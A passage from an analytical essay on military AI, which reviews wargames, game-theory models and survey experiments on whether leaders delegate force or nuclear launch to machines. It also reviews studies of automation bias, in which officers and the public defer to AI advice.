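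Chivvis and Kavanagh also think that people short of time might instead go along with the machine. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table, since a junior analyst would hesitate to contradict either. The workshop's participants could stop to ask how the assistant worked, but officials with ten minutes to decide might not. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore want officials to practise with such systems before a crisis, while they have time to learn where the advice tends to go wrong.

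Others are more pessimistic. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) offers a formal model in which stress and bias increase a leader's errors, extra time reduces them, and deterrence fails if they pass a critical level. Modern weapons make that failure more likely by cutting the time available. The model is theoretical and has not been tested by experiment, but it suggests that governments can choose whether to use the minutes AI saves to think or to act sooner.

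### Seconds at sea, hours in the capital

The speed argument is strongest for missile defence. A ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 28 kilometres away. At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives 31 seconds later. If the ship must fire at least ten seconds before impact, the crew has about 20 seconds to decide. An officer who needs ten seconds to check each missile can check only two, so if eight arrive together, six get through unless the officer approves them as a group or lets the machine fire. These numbers are rough, but more training wouldn't change the result much.

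Even when a crew has only 20 seconds to respond, the captain can make the decision to delegate hours before an attack. After considering what else is in the area, the captain can switch on automatic fire against missiles and limit it to targets that fly very fast and very low. The militia boats in the Taiwan game are much slower. At 30 knots, a boat needs more than three minutes to cover three kilometres, which gives an officer on the ship enough time to look at it and decide whether to fire.

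Physics alone seldom sets the deadline for decisions about escalation. The president in the Nuclear Biscuit has to hurry because of a policy called launch under attack. This is the option to fire land-based missiles after Russia has launched but before its missiles hit about 30 minutes later, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. A president who gives up that option may lose the missiles in the silos but finds out whether the attack was real, and submarines at sea could still retaliate the next day.

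In September 1983, Soviet computers wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes and a protocol to follow, and he decided that the alert was a glitch. His decision shows that a short deadline doesn't force people to obey a machine, though one case doesn't show that they usually resist under pressure.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that machines will never get the authority to launch, because the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on politics and war. Leaders probably do want to keep that choice. But giving a machine that authority in advance is also a political choice, and a leader with hours to decide might still make it out of fear that the enemy's machines would launch without delay.

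## Do opponents give leaders a reason to give up control?

An opponent can give a leader two reasons to automate. If the opponent's machines react within seconds, the leader may automate to keep up. The leader may also automate to frighten the opponent, because a threat is easier to believe if nobody can call it off. A leader who only wants to keep up would leave a human in the loop if that didn't slow the response, but the threat depends on removing the human.

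### Keeping up with a faster rival

Some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans expect "hyperwar", both terms for combat too fast for people to control (CNAS, 2021). CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that competition could then make handing control to machines seem necessary, even though leaders might lose control of escalation and find the war harder to end. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that states might respond to the faster pace in dangerous ways.

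But a leader may automate for reasons other than the rival. This table ranks four situations from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for two imaginary leaders.

| Situation | Leader who thinks speed decides wars | Leader who mainly fears accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side automates | 3 | 4 |
| Only the leader automates | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival automates | 1 | 1 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |

A leader who thinks speed decides wars should automate whatever the rival does, because automating gives the better outcome both when the rival keeps humans in control (4 rather than 3) and when it automates (2 rather than 1). If both leaders think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up worse off than if neither had automated. A leader who fears accidents should automate only if the rival does. Two such leaders are in an assurance game, and good evidence that the other side has kept humans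 in control could be enough to keep both from automating. To find out which kind of leader is more common, researchers would have to vary whether the rival automates and see whether players do the same.

A leader could also respond with something other than automation. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird predicted that Russia would rely more on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles instead of trying to match American autonomous weapons. Russia's budget was tight, and it had seldom matched new American capabilities since the Cold War.

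That could be dangerous even if Russia delegated nothing. Laird imagines NATO trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltics around 2030. NATO's drone swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. NATO regards this as ordinary warfare, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same defences and command posts. Leaders in Moscow might conclude that NATO was targeting their nuclear weapons, and use them while they still could.

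### Escalation at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all already adopted AI and autonomous weapons. China was the dominant power in its region, and the other three were trying to balance against it. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

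Opponents did give leaders a reason to give up control in this game. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step it considers harmless and the other treats it as a provocation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting went on to kill people, and the first deaths made the players far more heated. Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring.

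RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's attempts to calm things down. Laird, who contributed to the report, gives an example in which one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks. The other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every opening, register the lull as a weakness and attack harder. They could also make the opposite mistake and classify a show of resolve as preparation for an attack. Laird is reasoning about future weapons, not describing moves in the game, but he identifies a serious drawback of automating to keep up, which is that a leader who wants to stop fighting may have no way to signal this to the other side's machines.

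RAND also concluded that the mix of people and machines on each side could change how a crisis escalates. For example, crewed ships and aircraft may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. That fits the players' reaction to the first deaths, since an attack on a crewed ship is likely to kill someone and bring a stronger response.

The game is weaker evidence about why anyone would automate. All sides had autonomous weapons from the start, so it could not show whether the Americans would have kept more control against a slower China. It was also exploratory, and because nobody has fought a war between forces like these, the machines' behaviour had to come from the assumptions of the people running or playing the game. The game does show how experienced people can lose track of a conflict once machines act in unexpected ways.

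### What if nobody knows how good the rival's AI is?

The crisis game in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what players knew about their rival's AI. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised Green State, a nuclear power. Its nuclear rival, Purple State, had a maritime dispute with Green State's ally, Orange State. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms. One group received an intelligence estimate of how Purple State's AI compared with Green State's. The other group did not know Purple State's AI capabilities. The rest of the briefing was identical.

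The game had three rounds, and Purple State's moves followed a script that the players did not know about. In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, with six each of diplomatic, informational, economic and military steps. Purple State then fired cruise missiles at Orange State's bases, killing about 20 Orange State personnel and four Green State advisers. In the last round, it struck Green State's own satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After the shooting started, players also had to choose which part of Purple State's military network to attack, such as its sensors, communications or decision-makers.

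The two groups' choices in the opening crisis did not differ significantly. Both combined several kinds of pressure instead of relying on force. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI inherently escalates crises. It concludes that not knowing about a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely only once the two sides are fighting below the nuclear level.

The finding of no difference is weak evidence that the groups would respond alike. With about 15 players in each group, the game could reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more in how common a response was. Players in the same room also discussed the crisis together, so their answers were not fully independent.

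In their discussions, players who did not know how capable Purple State's AI was wanted to find out, and favoured more diplomacy. They thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's capabilities. The leader who mainly fears accidents would behave this way, because that leader needs to know whether the rival has automated. Players who knew about Purple State's AI worried that its automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack, but they still thought the surveillance was essential.

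However, the researchers varied what players knew about the rival's AI and measured which responses players chose. They did not vary whether the rival had let machines decide, or measure how much authority players would give their own machines. CSIS expects that senior leaders are unlikely to leave all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm. That may be right, but the game did not test it.

CSIS identifies a danger in attacking a rival's machines. If Green State blinds Purple State's sensors and cuts its communications, it could set off an automatic system like the Soviet Dead Hand. That risk would give Green State a reason to leave parts of Purple State's network alone, but it could do so only if its spies had found out which parts to avoid.

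Leaders may easily misjudge a rival's automation. The defence writer Peter W. Singer points out in AI Frontiers that nobody can easily tell how well a rival's AI would perform in battle, whereas ships and missiles can be counted. Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, even though those weapons could be counted. A leader could automate to keep pace with a rival who had automated much less than everyone thought.

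### Races between companies and states

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe competitive pressure over a much longer period. In their exercise, Intelligence Rising, players run governments and technology companies that are racing to build AI powerful enough to transform society. The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

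Companies in these games usually assured governments that they cared about safety, but often gave it less priority internally. Players tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Players found it hard to agree to slow down, and deception was common even after they had signed an agreement. American companies and leaders often disagreed about using AI in autonomous weapons, but they settled these disputes by trading policies or resources.

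Intelligence Rising did not measure delegation. A company that skips safety tests has not given a machine authority to use force, although an army that later buys its product may be trusting a machine that nobody has tested properly. The evidence is what three senior facilitators recalled in interviews with an independent expert, rather than a count of players' decisions. The designers built a race into the game, partly to teach people about catastrophic risks, so it can show how players behave in a race but not how often real governments would start one.

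If rivals break their promises as often as players did in these games, a leader who mainly fears accidents cannot count on the other side's restraint and may automate as a precaution.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

A leader who automates to frighten an opponent is following an older argument, which Schwartz and Horowitz trace to the economist Thomas Schelling. It starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver scores 1 point for winning, −1 for losing, 0 if both swerve, and −100 if they crash.

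Let p be the chance that the other driver keeps going. Driving straight on is worth (1 − p) − 100p on average, and swerving is worth −p. So a driver should swerve if p is more than 1 percent.

It is hard to convince the other driver that the chance is that high, because each knows the other would rather lose than die and so has little reason to believe a promise to keep going. But if one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, and the other must choose between losing and dying.

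Nuclear threats have the same difficulty. If a leader threatens to use nuclear weapons over a small piece of territory, a nuclear-armed opponent may doubt the threat, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Leaders can make such threats more believable by publicly staking their reputation on them or by delegating to officers who might act rashly, but in either case a person must still choose to launch. A machine set to launch when the opponent crosses a line would do so despite the risk of retaliation, unless somebody programmed it to take that risk into account.

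Schelling also described a way to threaten disaster without making it certain. A mountaineer roped to a rival cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip. An automatic launch system combines the two methods, because its owner promises that it will launch if the opponent crosses a set line, and it might also launch by mistake.

In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it, believes there is no spare, and still has time and room to swerve. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets have built a doomsday machine but have not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers, so it deters nobody. Both drivers also die if they throw away their wheels at the same moment, which makes copying a rival especially dangerous. A leader who fears falling behind has a reason to automate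 when a rival does, but once the rival cannot swerve, the only safe response is to keep the wheel and swerve.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies similar reasoning to a naval blockade. The defender has set its uncrewed ships to attack any foreign vessel within a certain distance, and an opponent's crewed ships are approaching. The outcome depends on whether the weapons work predictably and whether the opponent has understood the warning.

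| | The opponent understands the warning | The opponent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are predictable** | Both sides know where the line is and what will happen there | The opponent has to guess, and may sail into an attack |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | The defender is bluffing, perhaps without knowing it | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks thinks the most stable case is one in which the weapons are predictable and the opponent understands the warning. This is hard to achieve because a ship looks the same whether automatic fire is on or off. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other throw a steering wheel out of the window, but an opponent would need spies or intercepted messages to learn about a change in software.

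The defender also has to decide whether to keep an off switch, which would let an officer stop the ships from firing on a fishing boat. But the switch also makes the threat less believable, because an opponent who knows about it can keep coming and hope that somebody will use it.

Players in RAND's game changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve and commitment. This is the game's most important finding about delegation, because the players were choosing how much control to keep and gave some up to influence an opponent. However, they were fighting with conventional weapons, where a mistake would have done far less damage than a nuclear launch.

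### How people respond to an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They all first saw a version in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there, but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then saw a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.

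The experiment varied who would carry out the threat. In one version, Putin would still give the order to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that he had switched the system on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

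The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. For the second survey, they removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024, they used this milder wording in a survey of 117 members of Parliament, who saw both kinds of threat in random order.

In the first survey, mentioning nuclear weapons at all raised from 35 to 56 percent the share of people who thought Russia would probably use them if NATO crossed the line. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The next table compares the effects of an automated nuclear threat with those of the same threat under human control.

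| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| Members of Parliament | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the perceived chance of a launch rose by over 13 points in a group of more than 1,000 citizens, which matches the second public sample in size. Schwartz and Horowitz call effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" because many respondents did not change their minds.

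The politicians thought a Russian launch was about equally likely whether Putin kept control (38.5 percent) or a machine had it (39.1 percent), yet they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians might also have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Both explanations differ somewhat from the one in the game of chicken, where the other driver swerves because a crash has become more likely.

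The public's answers only partly fit the game too. In the first survey, the greater perceived chance of a launch explained a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to defy Putin. Fear of an accident might explain some of the rest, although backing down offers less safety if the machine might launch even when NATO stays behind the line. The members of Parliament estimated the risk of an accidental launch at 26 percent with Putin in control and 28 percent with the machine, so they apparently thought automation made little difference. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith than the public in the tests that a government would run before using such a machine.

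Politicians who thought there was nearly a 40 percent chance of a nuclear launch would all have backed down if they had scored the outcomes as the drivers above did. Many did not back down, perhaps because they thought abandoning an ally would be far worse than losing a game of chicken, or because they doubted that one nuclear weapon would lead to all-out war.

Explicit nuclear threats also made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. Automating the threat did not significantly add to this reaction, so a leader who had already decided to threaten a nuclear strike would face little extra backlash for handing it to a machine, at least from the British public.

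The experiments probably overstate how well an automated threat would work in practice, because respondents learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the system was on. A real government might have only Putin's claim that it was. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such a claim would be extremely difficult to verify, since no state would share the program's code and risk revealing a weakness. But they argue that a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to worry an opponent.

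### Would leaders make such a threat?

All of the respondents were on the side being threatened. Nobody played Putin and had to decide whether to switch the machine on, so the experiments show that automation might help a leader intimidate an opponent, but not that leaders would choose it.

The scores from the game of chicken suggest that most leaders should not give up control. Suppose an ordinary nuclear threat makes the opponent back down half the time, and the leader gives way if it fails. The leader wins 1 point half the time and loses 1 point half the time, for an average of 0. If an automated threat fails, the two sides crash and the leader loses 100 points. If q is the chance that the opponent backs down, the leader's average is q × 1 − (1 − q) × 100, which is above 0 only if q is more than 99 percent. Raising q from 50 to 59 percent, a change like the one among members of Parliament,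 would leave the average at about −40.

A desperate leader might lose 50 points by giving way, instead of 1, if it meant losing a war and perhaps being overthrown. The ordinary threat would then be worth −24.5 on average, and the automated one would be better if it worked at least about 75 percent of the time. Accidental launches would raise the required success rate, but the example shows why Schwartz and Horowitz worry about leaders who are losing on the battlefield and states that fear a strike on their leadership or a very rapid conventional defeat. They think most leaders are unlikely to automate a nuclear launch.

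Leaders can also announce that the machine is on while leaving it off. If the opponent believes them, they get the benefit of the threat without the risk of actually giving up control. The teams in the International Crisis Wargame that announced "dead hand" orders may have been bluffing in this way. But the more attractive bluffing is, the less reason opponents have to believe anyone who claims to have handed control to a machine.

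Singer gives technical and legal reasons for doubting that any government will hand nuclear launch to a machine. An enemy could feed an AI false data, and engineers have no data from nuclear wars to train it on. Legal barriers include the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop, and the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Singer admits that governments could change or ignore these rules.

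He puts more weight on politics. Leaders seldom lack confidence in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry, since only 3 percent of people in the country think we should trust information from AI almost all the time. Autocrats guard their power even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch.

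Singer thinks armed forces don't need AI for this task either. They want it to find and hit moving targets repeatedly, whereas planners choose most nuclear targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

These are good reasons to doubt that a government would ask an AI to judge whether to start a nuclear war. They apply less well to a machine meant to make a threat believable. Such a machine could use a simple rule and a few sensors, as Perimeter did for part of its work, so it would need no training data, although an enemy could still deceive the sensors. Officers could launch just as efficiently, but they might refuse or be persuaded not to, and the owner would be using the machine to avoid that. The Chinese requests are useful evidence of what the army openly wants to buy, but they might not include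 a secret launch system.

Leaders' wish to keep control is a harder objection to answer, because irrevocably handing a decision to a machine means giving up control. Still, a leader who chose what would trigger a launch and switched on the machine might feel that it was carrying out his decision, not replacing it. Singer agrees with Schwartz and Horowitz about most governments but disagrees with them about the few that might be desperate enough to give up control. Researchers could test this with a game in which they tell some teams that they are about to lose a war, give them an automatic launch system, and let live opponents decide whether to believe them.

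## Do people who keep the final say defer to the machine anyway?

A government that resists all these pressures can still require a person to approve every use of force, as the groups in Keating's session did. That person has formal control because the machine may not fire without their consent, but they have actual control only if they would reject a bad recommendation. If an officer would approve a wrong target as readily as a right one, the machine in effect makes the decision, although nobody has delegated it.

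An officer's approval rate doesn't show whether they defer to the machine. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, and ten of them are mistakes. One officer finds the ten mistakes and rejects them. Another is too tired to look properly, rejects ten targets at random and probably lets about nine of the mistakes through. Both have approved 90 targets. To tell the officers apart, someone has to know which targets were mistakes, and in a war they may find that out too late or never.

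### Telling bias from bad luck

In an experiment, researchers can ask for an answer both before and after the advice, as in the face-matching study. If only two answers are possible and the advice contradicts the first one, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | The person keeps the first answer | The person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rejects bad advice | Follows bad advice |
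| Wrong | Right | Rejects good advice | Follows good advice |

Following bad advice suggests automation bias and rejecting good advice suggests algorithm aversion, but a single mistake proves neither, because people have to choose before they know whether the advice is good.

Suppose an officer is right 70 percent of the time, an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the adviser is right in 27 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.9) and only the officer in 7 percent (0.7 × 0.1), so the adviser is right in about four out of five disagreements. An officer with no other information should switch every time, even though this sometimes means giving up a right answer.

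If the adviser is right only half the time, the figures become 15 and 35 percent, and the officer should ignore the advice. An officer who switches anyway shows automation bias, provided there was some way to know how poor the adviser was. Refusing to switch when the adviser is right 90 percent of the time shows algorithm aversion.

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment of this kind with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's:

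1. They learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised on five pictures with no time limit, and found out each time whether they were right.
3. They saw a new picture and had ten seconds to identify the aircraft.
4. They read a recommendation from a supposed team member, which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.
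5. They kept their first answer or changed it.

Participants repeated the last three steps for ten pictures. The last five pictures hid more of the aircraft, and participants had only seven seconds for each. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the well-tested adviser was no better than a coin toss, though participants had no reason to suspect this.

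People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so they probably gave way in nearly half of disagreements. The type of adviser mattered less than one might expect. The well-tested human persuaded people most often, but among advisers still in training, the AI was more persuasive than the human. People therefore seem more willing to trust an unproven machine than an unproven person.

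Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much participants already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of switching after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

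The curve shows how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. Experts who switched less might have had better judgement or just been more stubborn. Another result supports better judgement, since among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. But the top of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on the quiz.

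The participants also did barely better than chance, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Participants who got every practice picture right switched answers in 18 percent of rounds after seeing the AI's advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

### Are future officers harder to mislead?

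Soldiers might do better than the public because they train to make decisions with serious consequences, or worse because they learn to rely on their equipment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

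| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| ... when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| ... when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias (easier rounds, AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion (easier rounds, AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The overall switching rates in the paper's summary statistics are 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

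Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, while the public barely did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the cadets' caution depended on the label being honest. In this experiment the label was worthless, and they still followed the "well tested" adviser nearly twice as often.

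The bias rates in the table are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where correct advice could not mislead anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following it, which was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The figures for aversion are much harder to use. They appear to count everyone who received right advice and did not switch, including people whose first answer was already right. The public's total of 1,592 rounds suggests this, since it is about what one would expect if the researchers had included every easier round with AI advice. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, a rate of 45 percent would mean that about nine in ten people who received right advice "rejected" it. Many of them had nothing to correct. The figures therefore can't show how often people refused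 a correction they needed, or support the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than bias.

### Is it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI made the cadets harder to mislead, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in several other ways.

The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. A person who recognises an aircraft has good reason to ignore advice that contradicts their answer. But wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, so the cadets probably had more chances to be misled and still made the mistake less often. The difference remained when the researchers took account of practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. Five practice pictures are a crude measure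 of skill, but skill alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The same analysis casts doubt on the researchers' own explanation. Cadets knew far more about AI than the public did, yet once the researchers separated the two groups, this knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice. If training helped, it may have been by teaching cadets to check their work or trust their own eyes, rather than by teaching them about algorithms.

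Motivation could matter too, since the cadets who finished the survey may have been the more conscientious ones. The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets to take part for a tiny amount of extra credit, and fewer than half finished. Timing could also matter, because the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and caught it making things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that the average person's understanding of AI changed little over the next three years. That may be true, but people can learn to doubt a chatbot without understanding it. An experiment that tested some cadets before their training and others afterward would be more convincing than either argument.

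The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Every participant who could change an answer had just received a recommendation, so the experiment could detect only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice.

### A robot's advice on whom to kill

People deferred far more in a study of imagined life-and-death decisions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine that they were operating an armed drone, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered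 again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot randomly disagreed with participants half the time. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of disagreements and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. In the second, with 423 people online, the figures were 67.3 and 66.7 percent.

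This made them much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72.1 percent of their initial answers were right, but only 53.8 percent of their final answers were right when the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain machine. People reversed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a camera-equipped box that displayed its answer as text. Their confidence in their first answer mattered much more. In the first experiment, participants who gave way had rated it at 49 out of 100 on average, and those who stood firm at 66. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they were somewhat less likely to be persuaded to kill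 than to be persuaded not to.

These rates look much worse than the West Point ones, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The task was also unusually favourable to the robot. Once the symbol had gone, participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, whereas someone identifying an aircraft in the easier rounds had visible evidence. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that it was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they want researchers to repeat it with soldiers and police officers.

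Some advice can't be checked against a right answer. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a human adviser or a robot, then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets moved towards that option, 10 of 21 with a human adviser and 20 of 41 with the robot. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 moved again.

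The robot was therefore about as persuasive as a person. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers just because someone asked them again. Still, whoever decides what such an adviser recommends has some power over the outcome, as do the planners who write a president's list of options.

### When a staff plans with AI

Officers on a planning staff have hours to find flaws in a machine's work, whereas aircraft identification takes seconds. In a US Army War College game on 18 July 2025, described in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the organisers initially discouraged one team from using AI because of problems in earlier games. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan.

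The plan looked sound but needed resources the team didn't have. The players noticed this only after half an hour. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan anchored the team, meaning that the players kept adjusting the first proposal they saw instead of looking for a better one. They say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

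This is a vivid example of someone deferring to the machine after the evidence went against it, but it is one remark by one player, and the team did find the flaw. People also anchor on each other's first drafts, so without a second team that received the same bad plan from a human officer, nobody can say how much of the anchoring was due to AI.

A second exercise that month produced a different kind of failure. Students on a course for army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first suggestion, so they did not just copy it. But neither they nor the machine mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought any such policy should consider. He had noticed the same gap in students' work ever since Taiwan dropped out of the news, so the AI probably didn't cause it. The AI did fail to correct the omission,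 which matters if officers expect an AI to catch what they miss.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but they also argue that generative AI cannot, by its nature, reason about unprecedented situations. A couple of exercises with a model released in 2024 can't establish that. An article in *Small Wars Journal* (2026) gives a more favourable account of similar work. It reports that AI helped novice planners at another army college produce more and apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 wargame.

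Deference might be easier to detect if people made their own plan first. On the podcast page *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (U.S. Army War College, 2026), a member of the college's staff replies to a reader's comment by describing an exercise in which a team of AI agents planned alongside a human team using traditional methods. The two plans were broadly similar, but they differed in emphasis and varied greatly in detail. A separate human plan gives a commander something independent to compare the machine's plan with, which the team with Donovan lacked.

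### Three decisions with real weapons

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode that identification with their own judgement. They treat this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. That label fits only if the crew saw the correct information and discounted it, because frightened people can also contradict a machine by misreading their screens.

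Stanislav Petrov also contradicted a machine when he dismissed a missile alert from the Soviet warning system in 1983. The system had reported only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve many more, so he had a reason for doubt that did not depend on the computer. If the missiles had been real, his decision might now be cited as a standard example of algorithm aversion.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system that tracked aircraft and told friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), humans were in the loop both times, but automation had helped keep them from understanding what the system was doing. After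 the second accident, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion.

The Patriot crews were also following their organisation's habits. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not with the operator's bias. They take a similar view of Lavender in Gaza, where they think the early reports of hurried checks were probably wrong and the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. An operator who follows such procedures may have no actual control, however carefully he thinks.

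### Targeting in the war with Iran

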